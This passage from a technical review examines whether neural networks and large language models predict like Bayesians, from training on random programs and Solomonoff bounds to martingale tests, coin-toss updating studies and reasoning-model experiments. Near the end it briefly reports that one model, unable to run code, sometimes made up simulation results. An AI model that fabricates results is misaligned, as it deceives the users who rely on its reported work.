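No computer can calculate M, since there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without printing anything. But it is easy to sample from a limited version by generating a random program, running it for a limited time and keeping the output. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used such outputs as training data in *Learning Universal Predictors*, treating each random program as a latent task. With enough data and a perfect learner, this would produce the exact Bayesian predictor for the limited prior. That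 predictor approaches Solomonoff induction as the limits are relaxed.

Their programs use a language with seven instructions, which move along a tape of memory cells, raise or lower a cell's value, jump, and print. The interpreter skips unmatched brackets, so any string of instructions runs. Most random programs are dull, so the researchers changed the sampling distribution and got 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that the prior stays universal after such a change if every finite program keeps some probability and no single infinite program has any.

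Grau-Moya and colleagues trained recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers of three sizes on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks did better, and loss was higher on the outputs of longer programs. All the networks had a lower loss than an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction, which the researchers calculated from a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. They call the bound loose but non-trivial, because the networks never see the programs. Beating it is weak evidence that the networks closely match Solomonoff induction, which itself does better than the bound because many programs can print the same output and the bound is based on just one of them.

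Networks trained separately on variable-order Markov sources provide a better check of the Bayesian account, because the exact predictor for these sources is known. In such a source, the number of earlier symbols that affect the next one depends on what those earlier symbols are. The largest transformer and LSTM matched the exact predictor.

The transfer tests are the most relevant to unfamiliar tasks. The researchers took networks trained only on random programs and tested them on the Markov sources and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the Markov sources. But the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small, and it was measured against uniform random guessing, which a network can beat by counting frequencies or copying repeated patterns. The results show that networks learn something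 reusable from random programs, but they are still far from universal predictors.

The prior still has a boundary, because each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. It excludes any source that needs more computation than that. The transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, even for kinds of source they had trained on, while the LSTMs did better.

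### What a very small prior weight costs

For an exact Bayesian predictor, low prior weight is a mild problem, because the cost grows only with log 1/w, where w is the weight of the true task. A trained network only approximates that predictor, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that for an approximation the cost can be far higher. Let η be the network's excess training loss, in bits per sequence. Compared with a forecaster who knows the task, the network's total extra log loss on that task is at most

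1.58 × ( log₂ 1/w + η/w ).

Suppose a task has a weight of one in a million and the network's excess training loss is only 0.01 bits per sequence. The first term in the brackets is 20 bits, but the second is 10,000.

The second term reflects a failure that can happen in practice. Suppose a task always prints the same binary sequence, and one training sequence in a million begins the same way. A network could forecast perfectly everywhere else but guess 50–50 for 10,000 symbols after that opening. Each guess adds at most 1 bit of loss compared with the right forecast, and only one sequence in a million is affected, so the training loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. On the task itself, all 10,000 forecasts are useless. Under Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit of program length halves w, which doubles the error on the task that a given training error could cause.

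This is a worst case. The theorem proves that such a network can exist, but not that training would produce one. A rule learned from common sequences can also work on rare ones, as it apparently did for Feder and Urbanke's coins. The risk is greater for tasks that share little with the rest of the training data.

Averaged over tasks drawn from the training prior, the extra loss is at most η. A network can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and very badly on a rare task. Li and Teng also cover the cases in between. If the test tasks come from some family, what matters is the total weight of the family, not the weight of each task in it. Suppose the designers reserve 10% of the training sequences for a family they care about. With η again at 0.01 bits, log₂ 1/w falls to 3.3 bits and η/w to 0.1. (The loss is now relative to a Bayesian predictor that knows the family.)

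This is an argument for mixing random programs with data from the intended use instead of training on random programs alone. But it assumes that η stays the same, and a wider prior is usually harder to fit. Like the earlier bounds that compare test and training probabilities, the guarantee fails if the training prior gives a test task no weight.

### Putting the prior in the prompt

A network normally stores its prior in its weights, so changing the prior requires retraining. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) puts information about the prior in the prompt instead. The prompt begins with several earlier datasets, each generated by its own task, and ends with the dataset of interest. All the tasks come from the same unknown prior. A doctor might likewise look at the records of similar patients before predicting how a new patient will respond to a drug.

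Each training prompt for their main regression experiment is made as follows.

1. Draw a number μ uniformly between −8 and 8. It defines the prior for this prompt, a Gaussian in eight dimensions with mean μ in every coordinate and variance 1.
2. Draw 21 regression vectors from that Gaussian.
3. Generate 50 examples from each of the first 20 vectors. These are the earlier datasets.
4. Generate the target dataset from the last vector, and train the network to predict its outputs.

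The earlier datasets contain 20 × 8 = 160 coordinates with mean μ, which is enough to estimate μ to within about 0.08. This estimate helps most when the target dataset is short. Before the first target example, a forecaster who knows μ has an expected squared error of about 8, excluding noise, compared with about 179 for one who knows only that μ lies between −8 and 8.

The natural benchmark is a hierarchical Bayesian predictor, which infers both μ and the target vector from the same prompt. In linear regression, the network matched this predictor closely when μ was within the training range. The posterior has no exact formula in logistic regression, where the outputs are yes-or-no labels, so Zhu and colleagues approximated it by sampling. The table gives the KL divergence, multiplied by 1,000, from a reference predictor that is given μ, for a target dataset of 20 examples.

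| Method | μ = 0 | μ = 4 | μ = 8 | μ = 10 (outside training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with earlier datasets | 5.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Network with the target dataset only | 12.6 | 14.1 | 37.0 | 62.7 |
| Hierarchical Bayes, by sampling | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Hierarchical Bayes, by a simpler approximation | 2.2 | 127 | 428 | 580 |

At μ = 10, the network was somewhat closer to the reference than hierarchical Bayes was. The hierarchical predictor rules out any μ above 8, whatever the data. The network evidently did not apply that cut-off strictly, and Zhu and colleagues conjecture that it extrapolates in the space of priors. This test is mild, because 10 is not far above 8 and labels become easier to predict as μ grows. The test tasks also aren't strictly outside the prior, because a Gaussian gives every vector some density.

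The network might have treated the examples from all the datasets as evidence about one task. To check, the researchers kept the target dataset fixed, changed the earlier datasets, and compared the network with a Bayesian predictor that makes this mistake. The network's forecasts were much closer to those of the correct predictor.

Another experiment tested larger changes of prior by drawing the vectors from Student's t-distributions, whose tails get heavier as the number of degrees of freedom falls. A network trained only with about 20 degrees of freedom still did well at 2.7. At 1 or below, where the distribution has no mean, networks did well only if their training had included sufficiently heavy tails. Hierarchical Bayes succeeded and failed in almost the same cases, so in this experiment the networks extrapolated about as far as Bayes' rule does.

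More evidence can even make a network perform worse. The divergence from the reference for a network trained with up to 10 earlier datasets rose from 0.0014 when it was given 10 to 0.032 when it was given 20, while hierarchical Bayes improved slightly. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the prompt. The transformers trained on random programs also failed on longer prompts.

The network's main advantage over sampling is speed. For a family of priors that twist a Gaussian into a spiral, it needed 0.006 seconds, while hierarchical sampling took more than 20 minutes to reach about the same accuracy. That test used a μ outside the training range. Both methods had a divergence of about 0.26 from the reference, so neither was close to a predictor that knows the prior.

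The test on real data gave the least encouraging results. The task was to predict air temperatures in small patches of central Europe, using two datasets from the same patch at other times. The table gives the average log loss in each test. Lower is better, and values can be negative because temperature is continuous.

| Training period | Test period | No earlier datasets | Two earlier datasets |
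|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2019 | All of 2019, new samples | −2.02 | −2.33 |
| All of 2019 | All of 2020 | −2.00 | −2.31 |
| January to mid-June 2019 | Last two weeks of June 2019 | −1.28 | −2.06 |
| January to mid-June 2019 | July to December 2019 | −0.39 | 7.13 |

The earlier datasets helped as long as training covered the relevant seasons. When it didn't, they raised the mean squared error from 0.007 to 1.25, on a scale where the training temperatures have a variance of 1. The network had learned how datasets from the same place relate to each other in the first half of the year, and that relationship did not hold in the second half. The June results did not reveal this problem, because the earlier datasets still helped there. The earlier datasets also increased the error of a version of the network that ignores their order, but by far less.

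Formally, this method is still ordinary Bayesian prediction with one wide prior, in which the latent task consists of the prior's settings and the regression vectors. It may cover tasks that lie outside any single one of the training priors. But the network must have been trained on the family of priors, and the temperature experiment shows what can happen when it hasn't.

### Designing the prior for one use

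If designers know what a network will be used for, they can write a simulator that generates that kind of data and train the network only on its output. Müller and colleagues' prior-data fitted networks work this way, and so does TabPFN, a later network of the same type that does classification on small tables. The simulator determines which real datasets the network handles well.

Li and Yang use the same approach for standard statistical problems. Their network processes every observation in the same way, averages the results, and uses the average to refine its estimate over several rounds, so the order of the data doesn't matter. On logistic regression tasks from its training distribution, with five coefficients and 250 observations, its mean squared error was 32% lower than that of maximum likelihood, the standard method. They suggest that knowing which coefficients are plausible helps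 when data are scarce. On larger datasets, maximum likelihood had the lower error because it kept improving, while the network's approximation error mattered more.

They also tried the network on real data, a catalogue of pulsar candidates with eight measurements for each. They trained it on simulated logistic regressions, calibrated it on part of the catalogue, and gave it samples of 500 or 1,000 of the remaining records. The target was the coefficients of a logistic regression fitted to all the remaining records. On average, the network's estimates were closer to these than those of maximum likelihood or two common methods that shrink the coefficients. This is encouraging because it shows that the network can find the best model of the kind it trained on, but the comparison did not test how well that kind of model describes pulsars.

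Li and Yang's bound for the case where every candidate model is wrong separates these two questions. Suppose there are K candidate models and n observations. Model k has dₖ parameters, and Dₖ is the smallest KL divergence from the truth that it can achieve. The expected divergence of the distribution that the network finally selects is at most

min over k of [ Dₖ + dₖ ln n / (2n) + C·τₖ² ] + C·√( (ln K + d_max) / n ).

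Here d_max is the largest number of parameters in any candidate, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The term τₖ measures a bias in the network's quick estimation method and is zero for a correct model.

For example, a simple candidate might have 2 parameters and a divergence of 0.10, and a complex one 10 parameters and a divergence of 0.02. Ignoring the terms with C, the simple model scores 0.146 with 100 observations and the complex one 0.250. With 1,000 observations, the scores are 0.107 and 0.055, so the complex model, which fits better, now has the better score. As n grows, its score falls towards but never below 0.02. Only a new candidate closer to the truth could lower that limit. The bias τₖ doesn't shrink with more data either, and the last term falls only as 1/√n, so on small samples the bound is little help in choosing between candidates that are nearly as good as each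 other.

The bound covers only Li and Yang's hand-built network. Their guarantees for trained networks concern average performance over the simulated tasks, in which one of the candidates is always correct. Good average performance on those tasks doesn't ensure good performance on data that none of the candidates would be likely to produce, the same gap that Li and Teng's theorem describes.

Adding candidates does little harm at test time. Going from 10 models to 1,000 only triples ln K, and it may greatly reduce the smallest Dₖ. But training becomes more demanding, because the hand-built network grows in proportion to K, and a larger network needs more simulated tasks to train.

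## Evidence from large language models

Researchers cannot list all the tasks in a language model's web training text, so they cannot compute the exact Bayesian prediction for a prompt or be sure that a test task lies outside the prior. When a model handles an unusual prompt, it may have learned something new, or its training text may have contained something similar.

Training after pretraining adds to the difficulty, because the argument from log loss to Bayes' rule covers only next-token prediction, and developers usually then train their models with rewards. One common method maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, an answer with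 a reward of 1 gains a factor of about 22,000 over an answer with a reward of 0. The formula looks like Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior, but a reward is not evidence about which task generated a text.

A language model may not have a single prior. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, then checked whether someone could sell each model a set of bets that was certain to lose money. For example, a model that gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite would pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return 1. When each question came in a separate conversation, the failure rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from 2026, failed in one scenario out of 30.

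### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. It applies to exchangeable data, such as repeated tosses of one coin, where the order carries no information. A Bayesian who treats the data this way has no reason to expect its forecast to rise rather than fall, so its present forecast equals its expected future forecast. In symbols, for every k,

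p(next value = z | data so far) = p(value k steps from now = z | data so far).

A Bayesian's forecasts have the martingale property, which means that the expected change from one forecast to the next is zero. For example, after 7 heads in 10 tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 8/12. The forecast rises to 9/13 if the next toss is heads and falls to 8/13 if it is tails. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the present forecast, is (8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 8/12, which equals the present forecast.

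Falck and colleagues had language models continue a sequence by sampling from their own forecasts, as predictive Monte Carlo does. They then calculated three statistics from many such continuations:

- T₁ is the average value in the first half of the continuations minus the average in the second half. It differs from zero if the forecasts drift. The experimenters also calculated it for squared values, which can reveal a change in spread.
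- T₂ multiplies each value by the difference between the next value and one k steps later, then averages the products. It is positive if, for example, a model tends to repeat its last toss.
- T₃ measures uncertainty. Each continuation gives an estimate of the unknown parameter, such as the coin's bias, and T₃ is the range that contains the middle half of these estimates. For a Bayesian, it should roughly halve when the prompt and the continuation both become four times as long.

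If the martingale property holds, T₁ and T₂ average zero. The experimenters compared each result with a 95% interval from a reference Bayesian predictor sampled the same way.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. The data were coin tosses, numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1, or records of whether patients had a fever and an invented disease. For coins and Gaussians, the prompt described the observations as independent draws from the same distribution.

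With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and 25 in the continuation, most results fell inside the intervals, though GPT-4 failed for biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Continuations of 100 tosses produced more violations. When the continuations were ten times as long as the prompt, a length tested only on the open models, the forecasts drifted steadily towards 1.

The models did worse on the Gaussian data. With a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property, even in short continuations. GPT-3.5's simulated values instead had too little variance, at 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the noise variance is 1 must forecast with a variance above 1, because the mean is also uncertain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

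On coin tosses, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as the prompts grew longer. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident on short prompts. The largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian reference than GPT-3.5 did, so Falck and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions made them less Bayesian. After they fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences from coins with random biases, it came closer to passing the checks but still failed some of them.

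### What a violation refutes

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. Their conclusion is right for the hypothesis they state, which concerns exchangeable data and a predictor that treats the data as exchangeable. But a Bayesian predictor whose prior doesn't treat the data as exchangeable can also fail their test. For example, if the prior allows a coin's bias to change over time, a long run of heads makes heads likely on the next toss, but the forecast for the hundredth toss from now stays closer to one half. The hidden Markov model in Xie and colleagues' theory isn't exchangeable either, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge.

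Any model that generates text one token at a time automatically satisfies a weaker consistency condition. Its forecast for a given future toss equals the average of the forecasts it would later make for that toss. The martingale test compares forecasts for different tosses, so a violation means that the model's forecasts depend on a toss's position in the sequence. The models showed this dependence although the prompt ruled it out, and a steady drift towards 1 doesn't look like a sensible adjustment for the possibility that the coin changes.

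Small errors also build up in long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore give more weight to short continuations. A model could predict well from real examples and still drift when it conditions on its own output. Conversely, a model that always gave heads a 50% chance would have T₁ and T₂ near zero without learning anything. The test also can't show whether a model is confined to the tasks in its training data, because models with either a narrow or a very wide prior can pass it.

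Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. A model that copied the frequencies of its earlier answers would also produce stable averages.

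*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related measure to written reasoning and debates. It tests whether a model's initial belief in a fixed proposition predicts the direction in which that belief later changes. For a Bayesian it should not, so a model that tends to strengthen its initial belief fails the test. This version doesn't require exchangeable data.

### Coin tosses in the prompt

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared small open models' forecasts directly with Bayes' rule and reached a more favourable conclusion. Before any tosses, all the models favoured heads. Even when told the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. The forecasts improved considerably after three example tosses, but they still did not fully match the true bias after 100.

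To study how the models update, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of coin tosses in which the bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 tosses. Ordinary Bayesian counting described the models poorly. The fit improved when the old counts of heads and tails were multiplied by a factor γ before each new toss was added. Setting γ = 1 gives Bayes' rule for a coin with a fixed bias. The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 for one version of Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for one version of Mistral-7B.

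Gupta and colleagues call this a slight discount and attribute most of the error to poor priors. However, the total weight of all past tosses cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is about 1.4 tosses for the lowest γ and 11 for the highest. Llama-3.1-8B had a γ of 0.88. A forecaster with that discount would typically misjudge a coin with bias 0.75 by about 0.11, however many tosses it saw, while one that weighted all tosses equally would be within about 0.04 after 100. Forgetting is reasonable when the coin may change, as it did here. The fit supports Bayesian updating only if one adds a prior under which the coin changes very often.

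Scale does not simply remove these errors. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 coin tosses, presented one per conversation turn. The small models' forecasts stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins better but often overshot, moving towards 0 or 1 when the Bayesian forecast was still moderate. The smaller models could also give visibly different forecasts when the same tosses came in a single message.

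Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from size in an older family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) instead measured how models from five families revise their beliefs about propositions, and found that larger and more capable models were more consistent with Bayes' theorem. Size may therefore help more with some kinds of evidence than with others.

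### Learning curves and long prompts

Another approach is to fit a Bayesian formula to the way performance changes as the prompt gets longer. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start with two hypotheses, the task in the prompt and an alternative. Let their prior weights be ρ₊ and ρ₋, and let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities they give to a correct example. After n examples, the predicted probability of the next correct answer is

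[ ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1) ] / [ ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn) ],

where K measures how much the model learns from each example. Let K be 1, and suppose the right task has a prior weight of 1% and gives correct examples a probability of 0.9, while the alternative gives them 0.3. The formula then predicts 0.31 with no examples, 0.57 after four and 0.89 after eight. Performance changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off.

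Arora and colleagues fitted this law to seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 16.3% of the typical probability, compared with 16.0% to 16.8% for three formulas with no Bayesian basis. They therefore describe their results as compatible with Bayesian learning, not proof of it. The Bayesian law did better on small networks trained on GINC, the artificial language of Xie and colleagues. Fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the next best formula.

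Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined prompts with a direct change to a model's internal state. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist. They also added a "steering vector", a direction in the model's activations associated with that personality. Their formula for the log-odds that the model answers in character is

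log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α).

Here b represents the prior, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are fitted constants (this γ is unrelated to the discount on coin tosses). Steering shifts the log-odds by a constant, as a change of prior would, while examples add evidence. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model would need 36 examples to reach even odds. Steering that added 2 to the log-odds would reduce this to 16.

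The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and at 0.97 for the number of examples needed to reach even odds. Predicting the joint effect of two different interventions is harder than fitting a single curve, so this is better support for a Bayesian description. But the formula describes averages over many prompts, and the experiment used personalities that a capable model could already imitate.

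The exponent 1 − α also departs from exact Bayesian updating on independent examples, where the evidence grows in proportion to N. With the exponent, each additional example still helps, but adds less evidence than the one before. If α is 0.5, 100 examples provide only twice as much evidence as 25. Bigelow and colleagues adopted the exponent because earlier studies had found that forecasts improve as a power law with prompt length. Arora and colleagues filled each model's context window with examples, found that many models got worse near the end, and left the last 10% out of their analysis.

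### Recognising a task or learning a mapping

A model's accuracy can rise with more examples either because it learns the task from them or because it recognises a task from training. Researchers first tried to separate the two explanations by changing the examples' labels, and the survey by Zhou and colleagues lists several such experiments from 2022 and 2023. Min and colleagues (2022) gave models examples with random labels and found that accuracy often fell only slightly. The inputs and the list of possible labels were apparently enough for the models to identify the task, as Wies and colleagues' theory allows.

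Flipped labels are a stricter test, because a model that relies on the usual meaning of "positive" will answer wrongly. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that large models could follow flipped labels in the prompt, while small ones tended to keep the usual meanings. These results come from models that are now several generations old, but they are still hard to interpret.

A model can follow flipped labels without learning a new task. Suppose its prior favours the usual labels over swapped ones by 1,000 to 1, and each swapped example is nine times as likely if the labels are swapped. After four examples, the odds favour swapped labels by about 6.6 to 1. So an ordinary Bayesian predictor would switch, provided its prior gave swapped labels some weight. Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on financial sentences whose three labels they had permuted, and their formula again described the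 results well. Three labels have only six arrangements, so the model could have solved this task by choosing among arrangements of categories it already knew. The same issue arises in Wang and colleagues' experiments with unseen labels.

Invented facts better prevent models from answering from memory. In one BayesBench task, models used up to 50 ratings to infer which of four types a film viewer belonged to, with anonymous labels in place of film titles. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of how the viewer would rate another film. However, the prompt described all four types, so the models only had to choose among known hypotheses.

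A new language would require much more learning, and Bigelow and colleagues cite earlier work on learning one from a prompt. Even if a model succeeded, both explanations would remain possible, because a language absent from the training text still has nouns, verbs and word orders like those of other languages. The model could learn it by combining familiar parts in a new way.

### Models that reason before answering

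The experiments so far mostly measure the model's immediate forecasts. Filbry and colleagues compared immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning. Their main task, ProteinWorld, uses invented protein classes, properties and laboratory tests, with new names and random probabilities in each of five worlds. The prompt gives the prior over eight classes and all the probabilities needed to interpret the test results. The model then chooses up to six experiments and updates its beliefs after each one.

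Without reasoning, all five open models tested diverged from the exact posterior after a few experiments. By the end, the probability they gave to the right class was on average at least 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian agent. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining errors were mainly arithmetic errors.

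A harder version of the task had no exact formula for the posterior. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, identified the need for a simulation, but when it couldn't run code it sometimes made up the results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and its error fell almost to zero. These models are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may not fail in the same way without reasoning or code.

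Fan interprets reasoning models as combining what they learned in training with a Bayesian search while they answer. The large improvement in ProteinWorld suggests, more specifically, that the model doesn't extract everything the prompt implies when it answers immediately, and that writing out steps supplies the missing computation. An exact Bayesian predictor's forecast shouldn't change when averaged over text it writes itself, because that text contains no new evidence. The model also uses the prior stated in the prompt, so pretraining only has to supply the method, much as Tong and colleagues' networks computed a function they hadn't been trained on through a series of trained steps.

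Reasoning could also help a model form hypotheses. Suppose a prompt defines a new operation only by the examples 2 ∘ 3 = 7 and 4 ∘ 5 = 21. A model might write down two candidates for a ∘ b, ab + 1 and a² + b, and find that both fit. A third example, 5 ∘ 2 = 11, would rule out a² + b, which gives 27. The model would need to know only multiplication and addition, and neither rule would have to be a task from its training.

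ProteinWorld doesn't test this ability, because the prompt lists every hypothesis and how to evaluate it. Filbry and colleagues' other task, the game 20 Questions, comes closer to testing it. The models had to propose the possible animals themselves and revise the list after each answer. The experimenters compared each model's beliefs with those implied by its own judgements about individual questions and animals. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions, but the hypotheses it generated were all familiar animals.
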